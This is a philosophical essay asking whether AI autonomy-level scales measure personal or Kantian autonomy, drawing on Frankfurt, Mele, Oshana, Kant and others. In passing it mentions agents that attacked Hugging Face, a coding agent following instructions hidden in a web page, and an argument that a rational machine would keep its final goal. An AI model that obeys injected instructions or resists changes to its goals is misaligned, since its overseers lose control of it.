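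An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants her desire to stay clean to prevail, so when she takes it she is almost a bystander to her own action. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt calls someone a "wanton" if he has no view about which of his desires should prevail and acts on the strongest. On accounts of this kind, autonomy depends on whether a person's motive agrees with her attitude to it. An addict with no objection to her addiction can therefore count as autonomous, even though she couldn't resist it if she tried.

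Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order desire is just another desire. The addict's wish to stay clean is about her craving, but that doesn't give it a special claim to represent her. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that desire will need backing too, and so on. Frankfurt tried to stop the regress by requiring her to identify wholeheartedly with a desire, but "identify" is ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). If it means acknowledging a desire as part of herself, she can identify with an addiction that controls her. If it means approving of the desire, the condition is too strict, because people don't approve of everything that is authentically theirs.

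Watson instead separates what a person values from what she merely wants. In one of his examples, a man who is losing badly at squash wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing worthwhile in doing it. On Watson's account, an agent governs himself when he acts on his judgement of what is worth doing. This avoids the regress, because a value judgement is a different kind of attitude and not just a desire one level up. But the account has its own awkward cases, such as a woman who judges that she ought to go to bed but plays the piano until two in the morning. She doesn't seem to have lost control to anything foreign to her.

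Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in her plans. People settle some matters in advance and stick to them, which connects what they do this week with what they do next year. Bratman's self-governing policies are standing commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. A man with a temper might adopt a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge when he answers a colleague's email, even though he still feels it. Bratman can also answer Watson's question about authority. The policy represents the man because it connects his conduct over time, and it would do so whether or not he had any further desire about it.

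All three accounts leave out where the person's attitudes came from. Alfred Mele's best-known case shows why that might matter. Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who developed her devotion to work over many years. Beth, an equally gifted colleague, has other interests and publishes less. Without Beth's knowledge, their dean has brainwashers study Ann, erase Beth's values that compete with work, and implant Ann's in their place. Beth now works as hard as Ann, endorses her own motives, judges the work supremely worthwhile and plans her life around it. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman seem committed to the same verdict on both women, yet most people feel that Beth's new life is the dean's doing.

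For Mele, the difference is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values, and left her with values she can't shed. John Christman proposes an easier test to apply. A desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to the process, as long as nothing interfered with her capacity to reflect. Beth would surely have resisted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of this approach, a person whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers".

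Oshana (1998) objects in *Personal Autonomy and Society* that all such accounts consider only the agent's psychology, and holds that autonomy also requires certain relations to other people. In a later book, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she writes that autonomous people have "de facto power and authority" over the decisions that shape how their lives go. Her central example is a woman under Taliban rule who can't earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, and may travel only with a male relative and with permission. Suppose she has thought this over and endorses it. On Frankfurt's account she may well be autonomous, but on Oshana's she isn't, because other people decide how her life goes.

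Conversely, under Oshana's condition, a newly released prisoner who is rational and lives in freedom is autonomous, even if he would rather be back in prison. He would lose his autonomy if someone else actually ran his life, but not merely by wanting that.

The table applies each account to the employee whose supervisor approves every step (test case D) and shows what would change if the supervisor stopped.

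| Account | What makes the employee self-governing | Effect of ending the approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | She wants to be moved by the motive that moves her | None |
| Watson | She acts on her judgement of what is worth doing | None |
| Bratman | Her conduct fits her policies about which desires count as reasons | None |
| Christman and Mele | She acquired her motives without manipulation and can reassess them | None |
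| Oshana | She has power over the important affairs of her life | Small, unless work dominates her life |

The approvals do not seem to matter on Watson's account, because an employee whose supervisor rejects a step still acts on her own judgement. The rejection prevents her from doing what she thinks best, but she chooses among the options that remain, and she may judge that keeping a good job is worth writing some inferior code.

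### Two properties that vary separately

These accounts support an argument that levels of autonomy don't measure personal autonomy:

1. A system's level depends on how far an operator is involved in a task.
2. Personal autonomy depends on how an agent's motives relate to its conduct.
3. Either can vary while the other stays fixed.
4. Therefore a level is not a measure of personal autonomy.

The backup script (case A) and the employee (case D) support the third premise. The script has no motives, but it is at or near the top of every scale that records only what people do while the job runs. If its author adds a line that makes it wait for a keypress before copying each file, it drops to the bottom of those scales and still has no motives.

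The employee starts near the bottom of the scale. If her supervisor no longer has to approve her steps, she rises several levels, although her reasons for working haven't changed. Now suppose that a colleague has the same job and the same supervisor, but works there only because a hypnotist secretly planted the desire. The colleague gets the same level as the employee but is less autonomous on Mele's and Christman's accounts.

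One could reasonably object that the script has no motives, so it can't be high or low in personal autonomy, just as a stone can't be patient or impatient. The argument holds without the script, because the employee plainly has motives. But the objection doesn't help anyone who wants the levels to measure personal autonomy, since they would be giving the script a top score for a property it can't have.

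The first premise isn't true of every scale, because some levels depend partly or wholly on what a system can do, as with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels or the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues propose. Mele's example of the philosophers extends the argument to these scales. The brainwashing makes Beth more productive, so she would score higher on a test of capability just as she loses control of her own values.

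Capability does matter to personal autonomy, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the usual conditions for autonomy into authenticity, which covers whether a desire is the person's own, and competence, which includes rational thought and self-control. A model that can't follow an argument for more than two steps presumably fails on competence. But a plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, so it can't require much competence. A programmer at the 99th percentile of skill doesn't govern herself any better than one at the 50th, and an agent with a longer time horizon on software tasks needn't be any closer to self-government.

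Even if this argument is right, a level could still be rough evidence of personal autonomy. Shoe size and reading ability can vary separately, but children with bigger shoes tend to read better. Among employees, less supervision may similarly be a sign of personal autonomy, since managers tend to stop checking the work of people who have shown judgement. To establish such a link for AI agents, someone would have to measure their personal autonomy by some other method and compare the results with their levels, and no such method is generally accepted.

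### Independence as part of autonomy

Oshana's account is the best basis for an objection, because it undermines the second premise. If she is right, autonomy depends on whether other people are in control, as well as on how motives relate to conduct. Operator involvement is a kind of control by other people, so a defender of the scales could say that they measure one component of personal autonomy. They could still be useful, as a blood pressure monitor is useful even though it measures only one component of health.

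Philosophers commonly treat self-rule as having two parts, the capacity to rule oneself and independence from manipulation by others. Some add that a person must be free of outside constraint when she forms her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist accounts of autonomy discusses Catriona Mackenzie's view that autonomy has several dimensions. One of these, self-determination, covers the external opportunities a person needs to make and carry out decisions that matter to her life. An approval requirement restricts opportunities of that general sort.

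But Oshana's condition applies to a person's whole life, whereas a level applies to one task. The employee needs approval for each step of her programming, but she decides where to live, whom to marry, whether to have children and whether to resign. Suppose another programmer works under the same approval rule, but in a compound she may not leave and for an employer who holds her passport. A scale of operator involvement puts the two programmers at the same level, although only the first is autonomous on Oshana's account.

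Someone at a higher level can even have less personal autonomy. A slave who manages his owner's estate while the owner lives abroad would be close to the highest level at work, well above the employee, because nobody approves his decisions or even hears about most of them. But he lacks authority over nearly everything that Oshana considers important, and his owner could sell him tomorrow.

Oshana's defender has a better reply in the case of software. A person's job is only part of her life, but a coding agent may exist, in the relevant sense, only from when it gets a task until it finishes. If so, control over the task is the same as control over its life.

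Even if we accept this unusual picture of an agent's life, the scales cover only a small part of what would matter. At every level, other people decide whether the agent runs, what it works on, when it stops, and whether its next version will have the same dispositions. These are surely what Oshana calls affairs of elemental importance. Even at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, a user still sets the task and can turn the agent off. Moving from approvals to standing permission would then give the agent more control only over less important matters.

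Besides the absence of control, Oshana requires that a person direct her affairs within a framework of values that "she has set for herself". A high level would therefore be at most a partial sign that a system is free from control, and it would not indicate whether the system acts within a framework of values it has set for itself.

Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life* (2014), gives the defender a more ambitious version of the objection. He drops the inner conditions and understands self-rule as the absence of rule by others. On his view, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it resists subjection to "foreign wills", and critical reflection and a sense of self-worth matter because they make people harder for others to control. If he is right, autonomy consists entirely of independence.

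Garnett's view supports the scales less than it seems to, because he doesn't count influence as subjection if the person would endorse it. In his example, if someone hires a hypnotist to help her stop smoking, the hypnotist's will isn't foreign to her unless he also slips in a desire to buy his book. Similarly, an employee who welcomes her supervisor's checks because she is new and knows she makes mistakes may not be subject to a foreign will at all. A timid colleague who obeys the same supervisor only because he dreads confrontation may be, depending on how much courage we can reasonably expect of him. A scale of operator involvement misses this difference, because it puts both employees at the bottom.

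Resistance also has to be robust, so a gullible person whom nobody happens to manipulate isn't autonomous in Garnett's sense. The coding agent with standing permission is in a similar position. Its programmer has stopped giving it orders, but it would follow them if she started again, and it might also follow a stranger's instructions hidden in a web page. Switching off the approval prompts didn't make it better at resisting either. An agent that refused the stranger's instructions would have something Garnett cares about, and it could gain this without moving up a level.

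Garnett notes that his account, like Oshana's, is about agents rather than individual choices. Neither account therefore settles whether someone is autonomous with respect to a single task, though philosophers do speak of autonomy in that local sense. A smoker, for example, can be autonomous in general but not with respect to smoking. So perhaps a level measures local independence, which contributes to a person's overall autonomy when the task matters enough to her life. The objection seems to support no stronger claim than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to connect independence with self-government until we know which kinds of independence self-rule requires. The scales were designed with other requirements in mind, such as safe driving and predictable software.

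Oshana's premise is also controversial. Diana Meyers argues that some people flourish by resisting the norms that constrain them, and Andrea Westlund thinks it problematic to assume that a woman who freely and authentically accepts subordination doesn't govern herself. Khader (2020) observes that feminist theorists have different intuitions about such cases. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see a central example of diminished autonomy. If Oshana's critics are right, control by others affects autonomy only through its effects on a person's mind, and the objection rests on a false premise.

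### Fixed goals

People who write about AI usually assume that a system's goal comes from outside and ask only how well the system works without help. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds this notion of autonomy "oddly weak". An autonomous car chooses its own manoeuvres, but someone else has set its goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. He argues that autonomy in philosophy generally means choosing one's own goal or principle of action, as when someone decides to devote herself to knowledge or to justice. He calls this "full autonomy" and claims that a machine could have it, though not that anyone can build such a machine today.

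By that standard, the employee has more autonomy than the coding agent, whatever the agent's permissions, because she can give up the company's project for one of her own. Standing permission gives the agent more freedom over the means, but the programmer still sets the end. Conversely, an agent that could change its ends might still have to request approval for every step towards them.

Several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, deny that a rational machine would change its final goal. Their argument is short. Suppose that a machine scores outcomes with a utility function *U*, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, and picks whichever action has the highest expected score. One available action, *s*, would replace *U* with a different function *V*. The machine has to judge *s* by the goal it has now, so it chooses *s* over some alternative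 *k*, which keeps *U*, only if

E[*U* | *s*] > E[*U* | *k*]

where E is the average score the machine predicts, weighted by probability. Take a machine that wants paper clips. If it keeps its goal, it expects to make a million. If it starts to care about postage stamps instead, it expects to make two thousand before it loses interest. Changing the goal is bad by the standard of the present goal, so the machine won't do it.

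Totschnig replies that this rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He argues that a general intelligence's final goal may well change as its understanding of the world and itself develops. For example, a machine that understood what paper clips are for might come to see holding paper together as the point, and stop trying to produce bent wire for its own sake. On his view, a machine would interpret and revise its goals in light of its values, which are higher-order norms.

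Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees that machines may change their goals but gives more mundane reasons. The argument against change works only for a machine that predicts perfectly and always maximises, and no such machine can exist, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. A machine might take an action that it wrongly believed would leave its utility function unchanged. It might also save time by accepting any action that scores high enough. If our paper clip machine settles for anything above 900,000 clips, it could adopt a plan that it expects to produce 950,000 but that also rewrites the machine's goal.

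These possibilities are real, but they don't seem to give a machine more autonomy. A stroke can change what a person cares about, but we don't say she governed herself by having it. On Mele's account, a change that bypasses the agent's own assessment threatens autonomy. Totschnig's suggestion that values guide the change is therefore more promising, although it then matters where those values came from.

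Dennis's more important reply is that an agent doesn't have to be able to change its utility function to be fully autonomous. A machine whose only final goal is the good of humanity might make paper clips while people need them, notice when there are enough, and turn to something more useful. It would adopt and drop projects all the time, and most people who watched it would call it fully autonomous. Dennis expects that Totschnig would disagree, because the machine's final goal never changes. But she finds it unclear that such a machine has only weak autonomy, and she thinks it would be odd for the answer to depend on whether its values are represented as symbols or numbers.

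The disagreement resembles the one between Frankfurt and Watson. Adding a second function above a utility function doesn't by itself show which of them represents the agent, just as adding higher-order desires doesn't show which desire does. The disagreement also matches a division among accounts of human autonomy. Some philosophers hold that a person can act autonomously from a desire so central to her identity that she couldn't will to resist it. For example, it would be strange to say that a mother who could never stop caring about her child lacks autonomy until she can. Accounts that emphasise reasoning often require the capacity to change one's mind on discovering good reason to. Dennis's machine does well by the first standard but may fail the second.

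Dennis seems right that a fixed final goal doesn't rule out autonomy, since the example of the mother is hard to explain away. But Totschnig has a point about how narrow most machines' goals are, which Dennis accepts in the case of paper clips. A being that cares about the good of humanity has to work out what that involves, which can take a lifetime, while one that cares about the number of paper clips has almost nothing to work out except the means.

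Being able to change a goal isn't enough for personal autonomy either, as the example of the randomised thermostat showed for ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy. We also need a condition for determining whose goal it is. Ferreira's test of retained authority doesn't provide one, because it doesn't take into account where an agent's goals came from.

Margaret Boden's proposal, which Wheeler describes and extends in *Autonomy*, grades self-governance without mentioning an operator. Boden ranks a system on three aspects of control. The first is how far its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. The second is how far those mechanisms arose within the system rather than from an outside design, as a flock's pattern arises when each bird follows a few simple rules about its neighbours. The third is how far the system can reflect on those mechanisms and modify them.

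Boden's three axes form a kind of autonomy scale, but they sort the test cases quite differently from a scale of operator involvement. The backup script scores zero or close to it on every axis. The coding agent scores the same with or without approvals, because the permission setting changes none of the mechanisms. The employee scores higher than the script on all three axes, however closely her supervisor watches her.

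Wheeler still doesn't think a high score is enough for full autonomy. In his view, a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. He then asks what makes a life-plan the agent's *own*, and notes that answering would require an account of the self. This is Frankfurt's problem again, and it doesn't seem easier to solve for a machine.

### An engineered history

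In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's account to robots and argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history. Engineers gave it the values it acts on, so it is in roughly Beth's position. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it wouldn't be morally responsible for what it does.

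An obvious reply is that upbringing shapes people too. Nobody chooses her first language or her parents' religion, and parents work hard to instil particular values. If people could not be autonomous when others had intentionally shaped them, few adults would be autonomous. Garnett accepts part of this reply. On his account, everyone is to some degree subject to the wills of parents and teachers, but autonomy requires only sufficient resistance to such influence.

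Hakli and Mäkelä need a relevant difference between engineering and upbringing. One candidate is that brainwashing destroys values a person already had. Beth lost her old interests and would have objected to losing them. But a machine in its first training has no earlier values to lose, so in that respect it is more like a newborn than like Beth. The difference may apply to later retraining, when developers replace dispositions a model already has.

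Another candidate is precision. Parents can't inspect a daughter's values, compare them with a specification and adjust her until they match, whereas developers try to do something like this with their models. They often fail, as they did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a result the designers didn't intend isn't therefore the agent's own, just as a child doesn't choose a phobia that her parents gave her by accident.

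The most plausible difference is whether the agent can assess and revise its values afterwards. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family bakery, and at thirty she loves baking. If she can imagine other lives, compare them with her own and leave if she finds good reason to, her love of baking seems to be hers despite her parents' plan. If they made her unable to question that love, she seems much closer to Beth. On this view, engineering rules out autonomy when it leaves an agent with values that it can't assess or revise. A designer could in principle avoid that, so an engineered history alone wouldn't rule out autonomy in a machine.

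Hakli and Mäkelä could add that the engineers would also have designed the machine's way of assessing its values. The daughter's capacity to reflect came largely from evolution, which has no intentions. This difference matters on Garnett's account, which holds that only another agent's will can subject anyone. Incompatibilists would consider it irrelevant, because they hold that we don't govern ourselves if causes beyond our control fully determine our motives, whether or not anyone arranged those causes. For them, mind control only draws attention to a problem that would affect everybody in a deterministic world. The comparison with upbringing would then count against human autonomy instead of supporting the machine's.

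van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, shift attention from how a system began to what happens to it later. They separate autonomy as being self-driven from autonomy as being authentic and from the self-governance that they associate with Kant. A laboratory robot that forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results without human feedback is self-driven, but people still prescribe what it does and how. Conduct is authentic, in their sense, when it goes back to what the agent has learned and experienced as an individual.

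Their model includes an agent's "accessible history", the things it has learned and achieved over time and can draw on when it acts. They concluded that the language models of the time weren't yet agents, but that adding suitable memory and tools might make them agents. Developers have since built many more systems with both. Whether these systems satisfy the model would depend on what each one retains and how that record affects its goals, not simply on whether it has a memory file.

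An agent's autonomy level also does not determine how much accessible history it has. An agent that runs for six hours without supervision and then loses everything it learned has very little. An assistant that needs approval for every suggestion, but keeps two years of corrections and has changed its approach because of them, has much more.

### The autonomy of the person who delegates

Paul Formosa's *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021) examines how social robots affect the autonomy of the people around them. Robots could help people achieve more valuable ends, make more authentic choices and become more competent at governing themselves. They could also undermine all three, and Formosa thinks the overall effect depends on how people design, regulate and use them.

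The same applies to the coding agent. A programmer who gives it standing permission so that she can spend her afternoons on a problem she cares about has probably gained some control over her life. Her colleague gives it the same permission, stops reading what it writes, and after a year can no longer tell whether the software does what he wanted. The agent is at the same level for both programmers. If the colleague then restores the approval prompts and accepts every command without understanding it, the agent drops several levels, but he regains no control.

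## Kantian autonomy and the levels

On Frankfurt's account, an addict who is glad of her craving can be autonomous when she acts on it. Kant would have denied this because he thought that autonomy depends on the principle behind an act, and that a craving can't supply the right kind of principle, even if the person endorses it. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) defines autonomy as the will's property of being "a law to itself", with no mention of supervision.

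### How a will can be a law to itself

Kant calls the principle on which a person acts her maxim, such as "I will lie whenever the truth would embarrass me". To test it, she asks whether she could act on it and also will it as a law for everyone. If everybody lied to avoid embarrassment, nobody would believe a convenient denial and her own lie wouldn't work, so she can't will both and the maxim fails.

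Kant connects this test to self-government through duty. If there are any duties, they bind a person whatever she wants, and he calls such a command a categorical imperative. A hypothetical imperative binds her only if she wants something else, as in "don't lie if you want to keep your good name". If the moral law came from someone else, such as a king, she would need a reason to obey him, perhaps fear of prison. The law would then bind her only as long as she wanted to avoid prison, which would make it a hypothetical imperative and not a duty. Kant concludes that an unconditional law has to come from her own will. It can't rest on her private interests either, since that would make it conditional. That leaves only the test of whether her maxim could be a law for every rational being.

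Kant calls every other source of the law heteronomy. A trader who never cheats only because she would lose customers is heteronomous, even though nobody threatens or supervises her and she is doing what she wants. Her honesty depends on her desire for customers, and she would cheat if cheating were more profitable. Kant describes such a desire as "an alien impulse", even though it is hers, because it comes from nature, and so nature gives the law. He applies the same reasoning to better motives. Someone who helps others only because their happiness matters to her takes her law from a feeling, and someone who does right only because God commands it takes hers from God.

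Commentators disagree about whether this makes individual acts heteronomous. *About the Groundwork* reports that Christine Korsgaard contrasts paying taxes heteronomously, to avoid a penalty, with paying them autonomously, because it is right. Thomas Hill disagrees, and the commentary holds that Kant's text isn't clear enough to settle the dispute. One could instead read "heteronomy" as a label for mistaken theories of morality. On that reading, someone who paid to avoid the penalty would still have an autonomous will, since she could have paid because it was right.

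### Negative and positive freedom

Kant describes the will as a kind of causality that rational living beings have. He defines its freedom negatively, as the ability to act without alien causes determining it. He considers this definition true but unfruitful, because it leaves out what guides a free will.

Kant's positive description of freedom starts from the premise that every cause works according to some law. A free will must therefore follow a law too, because otherwise its choices would be accidents. But the law can't come from outside, or the will wouldn't be free, so the will must give itself the law, which is autonomy. Since Kant has already argued that a self-given law can only be the moral law, he concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

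One could accept the two steps and still reject the conclusion. Bratman's self-governing policies are also laws that a person gives herself, and a policy of putting her painting before everything else needn't be a law for everyone. Kant would answer that such a policy rests on a desire to paint, so the law again comes from nature. His answer depends on the claim that every desire is alien in the relevant sense, which most philosophers of personal autonomy would probably reject.

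### The turnspit

Kant mentions a turnspit in a passage about theft in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A turnspit rotates meat over a fire, and in Kant's day some ran on a weight or spring that a cook wound up. If every event follows necessarily from earlier ones, the theft followed from events no longer in the thief's power. Some philosophers replied that he was free anyway, because the immediate causes were his own thoughts and desires. Kant compares this to calling a projectile's flight free once nothing pushes it, or a clock's motion free because the clock drives its own hands.

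Kant calls this reply a "wretched subterfuge". If each state of the thief results from an earlier one, it makes no difference whether the causes are inside or outside him, or whether they are instincts or ideas of reason. His freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, which, "when once it is wound up, accomplishes its motions of itself".

The backup script (case A) closely resembles Kant's turnspit, with a timer in place of the spring. It gets high levels because it runs by itself, and Kant rejects that as a basis for freedom.

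The coding agent with standing permission (case C) is less simple because it reads error messages, compares repairs and drops a plan that isn't working. Kant allows for something like this when he borrows Leibniz's term *automaton spirituale* for an automaton driven by ideas instead of matter, and he puts it in the same class as the turnspit. If each step only follows from the one before, better reasoning wouldn't make the agent autonomous in Kant's sense. Neither would removing the approval prompts, which only lets the agent run longer before anyone intervenes.

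But the passage doesn't show that people are free and machines aren't. Kant accepts that the thief's actions are events in time and have causes. He writes that with enough insight into a man's character, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse. He still considers the man free, because he thinks the man also exists as a "thing in itself", outside time, where nothing earlier can determine his will. Kant's evidence is that the thief recognises he ought not to have stolen, which Kant takes to imply that he could have refrained.

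Determinism therefore can't separate the agent in C from the employee in D, but they could differ in whether each recognises a law that binds it. Kant adds that a being which can act only under the idea of its own freedom is free for practical purposes, since nobody can reason while regarding her own judgements as directed from outside. A programmer who concludes that some code is safe, for example, can't treat that conclusion as something that merely happened to her. It is hard to tell from a coding agent's output whether it reasons under this idea or only writes what a being that did so would write.

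Many readers will not believe in Kant's timeless self, but they can still accept the narrower point that a device running by itself is no evidence that it gives itself a law.

### Why the levels can't measure it

Most of the scales measure how closely an agent is supervised, whereas Kantian autonomy depends on where the agent's principle comes from. Two programmers might both report their test results honestly under a strict supervisor, one because she couldn't will that everyone falsify results when it suits them, and the other because the supervisor would notice. These scales would place both at the same level. When the supervisor leaves, both rise by the same amount, but the second programmer starts to cheat, which reveals a difference in their principles that was already there.

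Scales of capability don't measure Kantian autonomy either. Kant distinguishes what has a price, because something else can replace it, from what has dignity and can't be replaced. He gives skill and diligence a market price, but holds that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of every rational being. A better programmer commands a higher salary, but her skill doesn't make her more autonomous in Kant's sense.

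Kantian autonomy also doesn't come in degrees that an operator could set. Kant ascribes autonomy, the will's property of being a law to itself, to every rational being as such, so a being with such a will has it on the first day of a job and on the last, whatever its permissions. On Korsgaard's reading, how often a person acts from duty does seem to be a matter of degree, and we could in principle count the acts. But the count would depend on the person's motives, which don't become purer when a supervisor stops checking.

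The employee whose supervisor approves every step (case D) can therefore be fully autonomous. She follows a law that she gives herself if she waits for approval because she agreed to when she took the job, and because she couldn't will that people break such agreements whenever they become tedious.

Kant's account of the "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings under common laws, supports this. An ordinary member gives the laws and is also subject to them. Only the community's supreme head is fully independent, with no needs and no limits on its powers. Members are therefore autonomous without being independent. Kant also insists that a person's absolute worth is the same whatever her circumstances, since "the essence of things does not alter through their external relations", and having a supervisor is one such relation.

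If the supervisor refused to let her warn customers about a security flaw, she still wouldn't lose any autonomy, because Kant places the worth of an act in its maxim and not in its success. Oshana would find such autonomy far too easy to have, since even a prisoner could have all of it. Oshana is surely right when it comes to judging working conditions, and Kant's concept isn't much use for that, but he wanted to explain how a person can be under an obligation at all.

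### Whether the scales measure negative freedom

A defender of the scales could concede all this about self-legislation and appeal to negative freedom instead. If negative freedom is independence from alien causes, then removing the operator, an outside influence on what the agent does, should give the agent some of it.

An operator is only one alien cause among many. When the programmer stops approving commands, the agent's training, its instructions and the text it reads still determine what it does. For a human being, Kant would also count her own inclinations as alien causes. By the reasoning of the turnspit passage, a thing fully determined by other causes isn't partly free just because those causes are now inside it, as when a clock's owner stops pushing the hands and fits a spring. Removing the operator is therefore not the partial progress that a defender might claim.

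Negative freedom is also an ability, and other people's influence doesn't remove it. The employee's supervisor affects nearly everything she does at work, but as long as he doesn't determine which principles she acts on, she has as much negative freedom as someone who works alone.

The scales measure something closer to Berlin's negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people. Kant has a similar concept, though not in these two books. His later *Metaphysics of Morals* bases legal rights on freedom as independence from constraint by another person's choice. This freedom is the defender's best candidate for a Kantian property that the levels measure. They may measure it in the employee's case, but they don't in the script's, because only someone with choices of her own can be constrained in this way.

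### Two uses of "heteronomy"

ISO/IEC's definition of a heteronomous system uses Kant's term but applies a different test, and the two tests often give opposite results for the same case. The table also includes a freelancer who works unsupervised and will do anything for money.

| Case | ISO/IEC: under outside control or oversight | Kant: takes its law from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A. Backup script | No, while nobody oversees it | Yes, in a wide sense |
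| B. Coding agent that needs approval | Yes | Same as C |
| C. The same agent with standing permission | Yes, if the programmer can interrupt | Yes, unless it has a will that gives itself laws |
| D. Employee who keeps the approval rule because she agreed to it | Yes | No |
| D. Employee who keeps it only from fear of dismissal | Yes | Yes, on Korsgaard's reading |
| Unsupervised freelancer | No | Yes, on Korsgaard's reading |

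The script's row uses the term "wide sense" because heteronomy, strictly speaking, is a condition of a will, and a script doesn't have one. Gransche's *Normgiving Technology?* uses the word in this wider sense, calling automated systems heteronomous by definition because they follow rules that their designers set. Kant's text gives this usage some support, since it describes natural necessity as a "heteronomy of efficient causes".

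Gransche regards technical "autonomy" as a metaphor that applies a human property to machines. He doesn't propose to ban it, since the word described the self-rule of states before it was applied to persons. But he worries that it keeps its human meaning when applied to machines. An engineer who calls a car autonomous means that it drives without help, but the word also suggests that the car could refuse the trip.

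His own test for human autonomy is the ability to make an exception. A person can accept that a rule is valid and applies to her, yet decide not to follow it in a particular case, which he thinks no robot can do. This test is odd to combine with Kant, because a person who exempts herself from a law she considers valid for everyone violates the principle of autonomy. What Kant calls a holy will would never do so, since its maxims always agree with the moral law. The ability to make exceptions may show that someone isn't a mere mechanism, but it isn't what makes her a lawgiver in Kant's sense.

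Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that there is a sharp boundary between autonomy and automatism, pointing out that learning algorithms work more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. The boundary is fluid if autonomy means independence, but it doesn't follow that it is fluid for self-legislation, because a rule that a system learned from data is no more obviously its own law than one that somebody typed in.

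### Hooker and Kim's argument

Engineers who use "autonomy" for independence tend to fear it. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that autonomy in the Kantian tradition would make a machine safe. They compare an agent that claims the autonomy to harm innocent people with a child who answers that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends it as his autonomous choice. Both, they say, have misunderstood the word, because an autonomous choice needs a rational basis. Their core argument has three premises:

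1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Hooker and Kim's own sketch of the argument has "if" in the first premise, but the conclusion needs "only if", which their definition of autonomous action supplies. They define an action as behaviour that can be explained in two ways, by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The definition comes from Kant's two ways of regarding a person, but it doesn't require a self outside time. It also means that a neural network's output, which causes a robot to move, isn't yet a reason. The robot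 would have to supply reasons as well for the movement to count as an action.

The second premise is fairly easy to satisfy. A driver who avoids a safe bridge because she once crashed there has a coherent reason, since crossing makes her nervous and she dislikes being nervous.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that if certain reasons justify an act for one agent, they justify it for any agent to whom they apply. Hooker and Kim infer a generalization principle, which says that an agent must be rational in believing that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. They imagine a self-driving ambulance that uses its siren on non-emergency trips to save time. If every ambulance did so, other drivers would ignore sirens, and the siren would save no time. The designer can't satisfy the principle by writing a separate rule for each route and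 hour, each used too rarely to affect other drivers, because the real reason behind all the rules is still to save time.

The principle doesn't forbid every lie. The office workers who hid Anne Frank's family told the police they knew nothing. Their purpose was to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved it even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

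A second principle forbids an agent to adopt a plan if it is rationally constrained to believe that the plan interferes with another agent's plan. A robot may still drag a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, because her plan was to cross if no car was coming.

The weak point is the word "coherent". "He wanted the money and didn't expect to be caught" explains a theft well. Hooker and Kim would reply that the thief's reasons contradict themselves once we generalise them. Perhaps they do, but this shows that they fail to justify the theft, not that they fail to explain it. People often act on plans that contain a contradiction they haven't noticed. If the reasons explained nothing, the theft would be as involuntary as a hiccup, and we couldn't blame him for it.

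Kant doesn't have this problem, because a will can be bound by moral laws without always obeying them. He says that a person can judge, of every unlawful act he commits, that he could have refrained from it. Only a holy will is incapable of wrongdoing. A machine with Kantian autonomy would therefore be bound by the moral law and, like a person, might break it.

### Objections to building a Kantian machine

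Kant's test looks unusually suitable for a computer. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggests that a machine could sort possible actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency, perhaps with the help of further rules. His *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011) considers three versions of the test, based on mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherence.

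Even a perfect version would show only that the machine can recognise which maxims could be laws. A tax program can work out what its user owes without owing anything itself. Kant's rejection of divine command also applies to a developer's rules. If a law imposed by a perfect God would leave the will heteronomous, so would a developer's flawless rule book, as long as the machine follows it only because the developer put it there.

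Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker press a similar objection in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). For Kant, a rational being acts on its *representation* of a law, meaning that it grasps the law as a law and acts accordingly. They argue that robots just follow rules blindly. They adopt a modest reading of self-legislation, on which people make the moral law binding on themselves but don't create it, and they think robots can't do even that. The rules come from what Kant calls a "foreign hand", whether programmers wrote them or the robot learned them.

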